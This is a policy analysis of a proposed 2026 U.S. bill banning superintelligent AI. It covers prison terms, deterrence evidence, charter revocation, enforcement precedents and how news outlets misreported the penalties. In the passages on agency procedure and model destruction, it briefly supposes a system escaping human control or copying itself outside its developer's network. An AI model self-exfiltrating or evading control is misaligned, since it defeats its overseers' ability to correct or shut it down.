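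Harm on that scale would also be irreversible, which is the best reason to punish people who build a dangerous system even if it hasn't yet caused an accident. Prison also falls on the person who made the decision. Shareholders ultimately pay a company's fine, and a board can raise an executive's salary to cover a personal fine, but nobody can give back years spent in prison.

### The case against

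Regulators learn about most AI incidents because companies choose to disclose them, and the threat of prison could lead companies to disclose less. By contrast, American aviation encourages disclosure. Pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA since the 1970s, and if they report an accidental breach of the rules within 10 days, the Federal Aviation Administration will usually waive the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover crimes. If recklessly building a dangerous model were a crime, a similar system for AI would leave out the most important reports unless Congress also gave immunity to people who reported quickly.

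Work could also move abroad. Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry and elsewhere had objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, and Marcus made a similar objection to the permanent ban. A prison term gives individual researchers, as well as their employers, a reason to leave. Sanders's data-centre bill would partly address this by blocking exports of AI chips for large-scale AI work to any country without comparable laws, so a company that moved would struggle to get American hardware. This would be less effective against a country that could make its own chips or smuggle them in.

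Because the definitions are uncertain, cautious developers will avoid some legal models as well as illegal ones, and they will avoid more of them as the penalty rises. Some of the abandoned work would be useful, such as research on defending computers against attack. James Andreoni, another economist, argued in 1991 that raising a penalty can also make convictions rarer, because jurors demand more certainty when a wrongful conviction would do more damage. Federal judges don't normally tell jurors what sentence a defendant faces, but many jurors would already know in such a widely reported case.

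### What research on deterrence suggests

Daniel Nagin reviewed the research on deterrence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that a higher chance of getting caught deters crime much more than a longer sentence does. He found little evidence that lengthening already long sentences prevents much crime.

Part of that evidence comes from young offenders in Florida, where a person who commits a serious crime the day after turning 18 faces a much longer sentence than one who commits it the day before. David Lee and Justin McCrary found that arrests fell by only about 2% at that birthday, much less than they should have if severity were a strong deterrent. In 2017, McCrary and Aaron Chalfin reviewed the wider literature and again found good evidence that more police reduce crime, but much weaker evidence that harsher sentences do.

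A 2% chance of serving 20 years and a 20% chance of serving 2 years both come to an expected 0.4 years in prison. If Nagin is right, the second threat would deter more people. Congress might therefore deter more violations with a well-staffed department that checked every large training run than with a long maximum sentence that prosecutors rarely used.

Executives at AI companies differ from the people in most of these studies, who were often young and acted on impulse. An executive has time to take legal advice and much to lose from even a short prison term. The closest research is Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues' 2016 review of corporate crime studies, which found little consistent effect from legal penalties alone. Combinations of measures worked better, and regular inspections with some cooperation from the regulator looked promising.

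Catching violators may be easier in AI than in most industries. Only a few companies can train the largest models, and they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Small models with a forbidden trait and copies of weights on private computers would be much harder to find.

Even near-certain punishment might not deter someone who thought the reward was large enough. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". An executive who agreed with him and expected to build superintelligence within two years might care little about a prison sentence that would start only after a long trial and an appeal. To stop that person, the government would have to halt the training run, by court order or by cutting off access to the chips.

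Overall, the research supports having some prison term more strongly than it supports a maximum of 20 years. A five-year maximum would probably frighten most executives almost as much. But a 20-year maximum would let prosecutors offer more leniency to a junior employee in return for testimony against the people in charge.

### What supporters and critics said about prison

People who have publicly taken sides on the bill have said little about any of this. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) has the fullest quotations from the AI company employees who endorsed it. Cerón Uribe, the OpenAI researcher, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Scholz, of Google DeepMind, said a ban on developing superintelligence would be "a positive change for the foreseeable future". Neither mentioned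 prison, and Scholz's phrase leaves unclear whether Scholz supports a permanent ban.

Steinhauser's call for "a more measured approach" is just as hard to interpret. He might have meant a shorter maximum sentence, civil fines, narrower definitions or a temporary ban. He mentions none of these in the statement Roll Call quotes, so he shouldn't be counted as an opponent of the 20-year term. In an opinion article three weeks earlier, he had called for Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement on AI.

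## What the "corporate death penalty" would do to a company

Sanders and Casar's one-page summary lists a single penalty for companies, the "corporate death penalty". It doesn't explain how this would work, including who would impose it and whether the company would get a hearing or an appeal. The phrase has no fixed meaning in federal law, so a usable statute would have to replace it with a defined sanction. It is unclear what S. 5493 provides. Cappelletti wrote that violations could bring "significant penalties, including" prison, which leaves room for fines or the loss of a charter.

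Before the bill's text came out, MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, took the phrase to mean that the government would force a company to dissolve, give up its charter and permanently stop doing business. These outcomes can happen separately. A company can lose permission to do one kind of business and still exist, or it can cease to exist while a new owner keeps running its computers and software.

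### How a federal charter would make the sanction possible

American companies normally get their legal existence from a state. Delaware, for example, chartered the main companies behind ChatGPT and Claude. The *Rhode Island Corporate Power Reset Act*, a state bill introduced in February 2026, describes charter privileges as "conditional grants of legal status" rather than natural rights.

States can revoke a corporation's charter. In 1890 New York's highest court dissolved the North River Sugar Refining Company for joining a cartel, and described the judgment as "one of corporate death". The cartel reorganised as a New Jersey corporation the next year and went on refining sugar. Modern courts are reluctant to go this far. In 2022 a New York judge, Joel Cohen, refused to let the state's attorney general seek to dissolve the National Rifle Association over claims that its executives had misspent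 its money. Cohen, who used the phrase "corporate death penalty", thought milder remedies could deal with the alleged misconduct.

The federal government did not charter these companies, so it cannot revoke their charters. The bill would change that for AI by requiring a federal charter. If the bill also gave the new department the power to withdraw a charter, the department could shut a company out of the industry without asking Delaware to dissolve it.

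The damage would depend on what the charter does. If it works like a licence, Google would lose the right to build large models but keep its search engine and YouTube, while OpenAI or Anthropic would lose nearly everything it sells. If the charter creates the company, as a national bank's does, revoking it could end the company. Sanders has supported federal incorporation before, proposing during his 2019 presidential campaign that all large corporations should need a federal charter. But Stan's description of the bill fits a licence better, because it ties the charter to one line of business.

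The department could revoke a charter only from a company that held one. No company would hold one during the pause, and some start-ups that built small forbidden systems would never have needed one. To close such companies, Congress would have to let federal courts dissolve them. Congress gave courts a similar power in the racketeering law of 1970, which lets a judge order "the dissolution or reorganization of any enterprise" while making provision for innocent people.

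### Who would decide, and on what finding

Congress could make the penalty depend on a criminal conviction. Since *New York Central v. United States* (1909), federal courts have held companies responsible for crimes employees commit on the job and at least partly to benefit the company, whether or not the board knew. A single research manager who recklessly approved a forbidden training run could therefore expose the whole company to dissolution, even if he broke company rules.

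The federal sentencing guidelines already contain something close to a corporate death penalty. If a convicted organisation operated mainly for a criminal purpose or by criminal means, the judge should set a fine large enough to take all its net assets, up to the statutory maximum. That rule is aimed at businesses such as fronts for fraud and would not fit an AI company with millions of lawful customers, so the bill would have to go well beyond current practice to close such a company for a single offence.

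The department could act without a conviction if the bill let it revoke charters on its own finding. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, it would normally have to give the company written notice and a chance to comply first. The department could skip this if the violation was wilful or if public safety required it, and it would probably cite safety if it thought a system could escape human control. A hearing would usually follow, often before an administrative law judge who works for the department. The company could then appeal to a federal court.

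At the hearing, the department would generally have to meet only the civil standard of proof, which the Supreme Court approved for agency sanctions in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). A company could therefore lose its charter even if a jury acquitted everyone who built the model. Large fines might be harder to impose at such a hearing. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not fine people for fraud without a jury trial, and a developer would argue that the same rule applied to its own case.

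The September 3 summary would leave whoever decides the penalty little room to make it proportionate. A company would face the same penalty for trying and failing to build a superintelligence as for succeeding. The words "subject to" might give a judge some discretion to impose no penalty, but the summary doesn't provide for a lesser one, such as a suspension or a ban on one product.

### What would happen to the models, data centres and staff

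According to the summary, the agency would supervise the destruction of a superintelligence, which suggests that the company's own engineers would delete the system while officials checked their work. The Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models before. In 2021 it made Everalbum, the developer of a photo-storage app, destroy the face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures. The company had misled users about the feature.

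Proving that no copy survives is much harder than deleting the files. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Officials would have to trace backups, versions saved during training and copies on rented servers, and decide whether to destroy smaller models trained on the forbidden model's answers. Access records would help, but deleting the company's copy would not destroy the system if it had already copied itself outside the company's network.

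The owners would probably get no compensation. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that Kansas did not have to pay a brewer whose brewery lost most of its value when the state banned alcohol.

If a court dissolved the company as well, it could appoint a receiver to sell the assets, pay the creditors and give anything left to the shareholders. The receiver could sell lawful models to another chartered developer, but no one could legally buy a forbidden model, because possessing it would be a crime. Most data centres would keep running, since AI developers rent much of their computing power from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, which could rent the chips to someone else.

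The staff would lose their jobs, but those who built the forbidden system would still know how to build it. A competitor could hire that whole team, and the founders could start a new company, much as the sugar cartel did. Banking regulators can deal with this by barring individuals from the industry for life. The summary includes no such ban for AI executives, although a prison sentence would keep some of them out of the industry for a time.

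### The bank-charter precedent

The closest existing mechanism applies to national banks, which get their charters from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator. Under a 1992 law, 12 U.S.C. 93(d), the comptroller can revoke the charter of a bank convicted of money laundering. Once the attorney general reports the conviction, the comptroller must schedule a hearing and warn the bank that it may lose all its rights and privileges. If the conviction is for a lesser crime, such as failing to report large cash transactions, the comptroller can choose whether to start this process.

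The comptroller does not have to close the bank after the hearing. The comptroller must consider whether senior executives knew about the crime, whether the bank had policies to prevent it and how fully the bank cooperated with investigators. The comptroller must also consider any improvements since the crime and the risk of leaving the local community without adequate banking. A bank that loses can appeal to a federal court of appeals.

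The comptroller is not known to have used this power to close a bank, partly because prosecutors have avoided the convictions that trigger it. In 2012 HSBC admitted that poor controls at its American bank had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million. It paid $1.9 billion, but prosecutors postponed the charges and later dropped them. Lanny Breuer, who ran the Justice Department's criminal division, said that HSBC would almost certainly have lost its American banking licence if prosecutors had pressed charges, and that the whole banking system would have suffered.

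TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to a conspiracy that included money laundering. Prosecutors charged it under the general conspiracy statute, which does not require a hearing on whether to revoke a bank's charter, and the bank kept its charter. It paid about $3 billion in total.

If a conviction under the Sanders–Casar bill automatically ended a company, prosecutors would have the same reason to avoid convicting a large one. A hearing with a list of factors like the comptroller's would make prosecutors more willing to seek convictions, because the company might survive. But closure would also be less certain, and the banking record suggests that regulators would seldom choose it.

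### Whether a criminal case can destroy a large company

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed without a court ordering it to close. It audited Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. As regulators began to investigate, Andersen employees shredded documents about Enron. The Justice Department charged the firm with obstruction of justice in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June. By the end of August, it had stopped auditing public companies.

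Arthur Andersen's sentence was only a $500,000 fine and probation. The firm was hurt more by the loss of many clients and by federal rules that bar convicted felons from auditing public companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions had not required proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then, most of its 28,000 American employees had already left.

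Many lawyers concluded that criminal charges alone could put a large company out of business. Gabriel Markoff tested this with a database of federal convictions in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013) and found that no publicly traded company failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. Andersen was a private partnership, so it was not in his sample.

Markoff's study is good evidence that large companies usually survive a conviction. It is weaker evidence about the companies that prosecutors chose not to convict, which may have been the most fragile. It also can't show what would happen under a law that closed companies directly.

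An AI developer's fate would probably resemble Andersen's more than that of the average company in Markoff's sample. Like an auditor, a chartered developer could not sell its main product without federal permission. Its customers might start leaving as soon as the department announced a hearing, because few hospitals or banks would build on a model that could disappear within months. Much of the punishment could therefore come before anyone had proved a violation, and winning an appeal years later might not save the company.

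That doesn't make the threat credible against the largest developers. Andersen's collapse left four big accounting firms. When KPMG, one of the four, faced prosecution over illegal tax shelters in 2005, prosecutors accepted $456 million and a promise of reform, partly because they feared losing another firm. Only a few companies build leading AI models, and officials might hesitate to prosecute one for the same reason, especially if the government relied on its products.

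A company could also have a subsidiary plead guilty in its place. In 2009, when Pfizer settled a case over the illegal marketing of a painkiller, one of its subsidiaries pleaded guilty, so Pfizer itself kept its access to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The AI bill would need to cover parent companies to prevent a similar deal. Otherwise, the corporate death penalty would mainly threaten start-ups, although prosecutors could still use it to pressure a larger company into destroying a model or accepting outside inspectors.

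### The cost to employees and customers

Most of the people hurt by a dissolution would have done nothing wrong. Few of Andersen's employees had worked on Enron. At an AI company, staff who hold shares could lose their savings along with their jobs. A hospital that built its record system on one of the company's lawful models might have to replace the system because of a different model it had never used.

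Supporters can reply that any penalty on a company hurts innocent people, since a large fine also costs shareholders money and can lead to layoffs. Shareholders would have profited if the gamble had succeeded, so it is reasonable for them to bear the loss. Andersen's clients found other auditors, and many of its partners and staff moved to rival firms. An orderly sale could reduce the harm further. When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation often sells it to another bank over a weekend, and most customers notice little change. Congress could give a receiver similar powers to keep an AI company's lawful models running until a buyer took over.

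This is a good answer for customers and most staff, but it depends on a rescue system that does not yet exist for AI. It also doesn't explain why the company has to close. The department could order the destruction of a forbidden system and suspend the charter until inspectors confirmed it was gone. That would deal with the immediate danger and do much less harm to everyone else. Closing the company would be easier to justify if it had hidden the system from inspectors or built another one after the order.

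## How news outlets described the penalties

For almost three weeks after the announcement, reporters had to rely on the September 3 summary for the penalties. According to the summary, anyone who tried to break the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors likened to those for nuclear weapons. Some outlets repeated these points accurately, while others narrowed them or made them sound more certain, especially in headlines.

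### Coverage before the text existed

On 3 September, the conservative site Townhall published Charles's *Socialists Sanders and Casar Want 20 Years in Prison for AI Innovators* (2026). "Innovators" could mean anyone who invents something with AI. Townhall's one-line description is closer to the summary because it links the prison term to "dangerous artificial superintelligence development". Only paying subscribers can read the article, so many people probably saw just the headline and description.

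The most accurate early account also came from a conservative outlet, the Daily Wire. In *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’*, Stoll quoted the summary's penalty sentence in full and wrote that Sanders "plans to introduce" the bill. Stoll also noted that Sanders's office had not explained how the corporate death penalty would work or whether the government would liquidate a company's assets. The article did not endorse the proposal, and contrasted it with a G20 technology meeting that had ended the day before, where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned governments against failing to take advantage of AI.

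Gizmodo wrote that the law would make superintelligence "as legally taboo as enriched uranium". That understates the ban, because power companies can get a licence to hold enriched uranium, but nobody could get one for superintelligence.

The Patriot Post, a conservative digest, ran the broadest headline, *Sanders Wants to Criminalize AI* (9 September 2026). Because it omits the word "superintelligence", the headline suggests that Sanders wants to outlaw all AI, including spam filters and programs that read X-rays. The subheading addresses his motives, calling the AI industry a "convenient excuse" for more government control.

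Two technology sites covered the bill in mid-September, perhaps because Sanders had posted about it on X on September 12. Tom's Hardware warned of prison for "AI devs who plow ahead" with superintelligence. The article wrongly called Casar a senator, misspelled his name, and wrote that "entities/developers" could face up to 20 years, although a company can't go to prison. It also discussed the bill's "specific wording", but the words it quoted came from the summary, and the sponsors didn't release the bill's text until ten days later.

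TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026) appeared the next day, and its full headline adds that the bill would "threaten developers with 20 years in prison". TechSpot likewise referred to a "penalties section", which was one item in a one-page outline. But it correctly quoted the part about people and companies, so a careful reader could see that the penalties extended to "persons" in general.

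### The Blaze and Glenn Beck

The Blaze, another conservative outlet, published a news article and an opinion column on the bill before its text came out. In the news article, *Can this new Bernie Sanders bill stop 'superintelligence'?* (4 September 2026), Chapados wrote that the proposal might please critics of AI but might also be "a classic case of bloated leftism".

Chapados quoted the summary's definition of superintelligence but left out two parts that affect who would appear to be at risk of prison. The summary covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Without the words "exhibits or", the definition seems to cover only systems that someone could modify to have these abilities, not those that already have them. Without the phrase about a broad range, it could seem to cover a chess engine.

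The opinion column, Haskins's *Bern notice* (2026), followed on 18 September. Haskins wrote that the dangers Sanders and Casar identify "deserve to be taken seriously" but objected to their solution. One objection was that overseeing the most advanced AI would be harder than running a railway or a postal network. Haskins described the bill's status more accurately than the news article did, writing that the sponsors had "announced plans to introduce" it.

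Glenn Beck, who founded the company behind The Blaze, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organised the statement. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed it.

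Beck's signature on the statement doesn't mean he supports the Sanders–Casar bill. The statement has no criminal penalties, and its ban could end once the two conditions were met, while the bill's ban is permanent. According to Blaze Media's *Bernie Sanders drops radical new AI plan* (2026), Beck also called the senator's proposal for an AI sovereign wealth fund Sanders's worst idea ever, and warned that government ownership of large AI companies could lead to disaster.

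In another Blaze column, *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a self-described conservative supporter of free markets is surprised to agree with Sanders that Congress and the media discuss AI too little. Conservatives who are hostile to Sanders therefore do not necessarily oppose restrictions on AI.

### Coverage after the text came out

The Associated Press obtained the bill's text before other outlets and described the penalties more carefully than most earlier reports had. Its reporter, Cappelletti, wrote that violations could bring "up to 20 years in prison in some cases", without saying which cases or identifying any group as the target.

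The headlines on his story did not mention prison. Fortune's headline quoted Sanders's line that "it doesn't take a genius" to slow AI down, and the summary below it mentioned the pause but no penalty. Roll Call left the prison term out of its report, although it described the traits the bill would forbid and the approval process in more detail than most outlets did.

Stan, writing for the technology site The Next Web on 25 September, linked to the bill's text and the sponsors' section-by-section summary. The article's headline is about the ban and the new department, but the title shown when someone shares the link says the bill would "jail violators". The line under the headline is more accurate, saying that violators "could face up to 20 years".

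Of these outlets, only Reason, writing in November, addressed the mental state prosecutors would have to prove. It was also the only one to list possession and funding among the forbidden acts.

The table shows how each outlet described the people who could go to prison. It covers only the headline and one-line description for Townhall, and only the subheading for Haskins's column.

| Account | Date (2026) | Who could go to prison | For what | Qualification |
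|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles, Townhall | 3 September | "AI innovators" | Developing superintelligence | None |
| Gizmodo | 3 September | "The individuals in charge" | Trying to build superintelligence | "Up to" |
| Stoll, Daily Wire | Early September | Individuals | Breaking the ban or the pause | "Up to" |
| Tom's Hardware | 13 September | "AI devs" | Breaking the ban or the pause | "Up to", but not in the headline |
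| TechSpot | 14 September | "Developers" in the headline, "persons" in the article | Ignoring the restrictions | "Up to", but not in the headline |
| Haskins, The Blaze | 18 September | "Violators" | Not specified | None |
| Cappelletti, AP | 23 September | Not specified | Violations | "Up to" and "in some cases" |
| Roll Call | Late September | Prison not mentioned | – | – |
| Stan, The Next Web | 25 September | "Violators" | Not specified | "Up to" |
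| Reason | 19 November | Anyone, with company policymakers singled out | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a forbidden system | Intentional or reckless violations |

### "Developers" as the target

Developers are most likely to face charges, but neither version of the bill limits the penalties to them. Under the introduced text, investors and private users could also be liable.

"Developer" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a company such as OpenAI or an individual programmer. Tom's Hardware's "devs" sounds like programmers, and some of its readers write software. A reader who builds apps with someone else's chatbot might wrongly think the bill is aimed at them. Ordinary app development would break the ban only if the finished system had a forbidden ability.

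Gizmodo made the opposite mistake by limiting the prison term to the people in charge. That reading fits the sponsors' press release, which described the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs". But the summary of the bill does not justify assuming that engineers are exempt.

Several outlets mentioned prison only in connection with superintelligence, although the summary applies the same 20-year maximum to people who break the pause. Stoll made clear that the penalties covered both the ban and the pause, as did Tom's Hardware in its article but not in its headline.

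### Deliberate and reckless violations

The early articles often described someone who knowingly defies the law. TechSpot wrote that the penalties should worry anyone who "refuses to adhere" to the restrictions. Gizmodo referred to companies "caught trying" to build superintelligence.

This was a reasonable reading at the time, because the summary refers to attempts and does not mention recklessness.

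Reason corrected an impression left by earlier coverage when it reported that recklessness is enough for the penalties to apply. A manager who took a serious risk while hoping to stay within the law might read TechSpot's description and think the penalties did not apply to them.

### The nuclear comparison

The comparison with nuclear weapons became less accurate as people repeated it. The sponsors' summary used the cautious words "similar" and "related to". Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that Casar then called the prison term the same as the penalty for "building a nuclear weapon" without authorisation. That is wrong, because building one carries 25 years to life, but Common Dreams presented the claim as fact by writing that Casar "noted" it.

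The technology sites repeated the comparison without telling readers that it came from the bill's sponsors. Tom's Hardware put the prison term "on a par with" the one for designing "a rogue nuclear weapon". TechSpot made the comparison its subheading, but ended its quotation of the summary's line on penalties just before the words about nuclear weapons.

Stoll handled it better, describing them as penalties that Sanders's office "compares to" illegally developing nuclear weapons. This wording makes clear whose claim the comparison is, though not whether it is correct.

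The error persisted partly because supporters could use the comparison to present 20 years as normal for a dangerous technology, while critics could use it to make the bill sound extreme. A reporter could have checked the claim the same day, since the nuclear penalties are in the U.S. Code, which is free online.

### "Introduced" on 3 September

The sponsors did not formally file the bill in the House or Senate on 3 September, so they did not introduce it that day. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said only, in the title of that day's press release, that they were "to introduce" legislation.

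Several outlets mistakenly reported that Sanders had already introduced the bill. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), published just after noon on 3 September, makes the mistake in its headline and first sentence. Chapados and the government technology site MeriTalk made the same error. The press release's web address may have contributed to the confusion, because it leaves out the "to" before "introduce".

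The mistake also appears in a public database of AI incidents and risks run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The title of its entry on the bill, *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026), is accurate, but the summary says that Sanders and Casar "have introduced a bill". The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and says that the database does not represent its official views.

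Other journalists described the bill's status correctly. Axios wrote that Sanders "floats" a ban. Politico's *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) described the sponsors as "preparing to introduce a bill". TechSpot and Tom's Hardware used the word "announced".

Readers who thought a bill already existed would mistake the summary's wording for the bill's text. They might not realise, for example, that the definition of superintelligence later changed.

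MeriTalk also wrote that the pause would last until Congress established safety rules, but according to the summary, the new regulator would establish them. The difference matters because the regulator could end the pause without another vote, while under MeriTalk's account training a large model could remain a crime until Congress passed a second law.

### Twenty years as a maximum

Townhall and Tom's Hardware presented the 20-year maximum as if it were the sentence. Townhall's headline says the sponsors "want 20 years in prison", and the Tom's Hardware headline says Sanders "proposes 20 year prison sentence". A judge would probably impose much less.

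TechSpot's headline and the subheading on Haskins's column are easier to defend because they use "threaten", and a threat usually refers to the worst that could happen. Both would still have been clearer with "up to". Tom's Hardware and TechSpot included those words in the first paragraph of their articles, so the mistake would mainly mislead people who read only the headlines.

The shared title of Stan's article has a related problem. "Jail violators" makes prison sound automatic, which it may not be.

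### What readers of headlines would get wrong

The headlines in Townhall, Tom's Hardware and TechSpot could lead readers to believe that programmers would get 20 years for working on AI, the same as for building a nuclear bomb. Fortune left prison out of its headline three weeks later. None of the four outlets mentioned in their headlines that investors and people with downloaded models could also face charges.

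The outlets' politics did not reliably predict their accuracy. Townhall and the Daily Wire are both conservative, but one had among the most misleading headlines and the other published the best early article. Common Dreams, which is sympathetic to the sponsors, repeated their weakest claim.

Stoll's article is the best guide to the September 3 summary. Reason gives the most legal detail on the introduced text, although its article argues against the bill. Its headline says that the bill "would criminalize today's AI", which is more certain than the law supports. The subheading more carefully attributes to the sponsors the claim that AI already in use has the forbidden traits.
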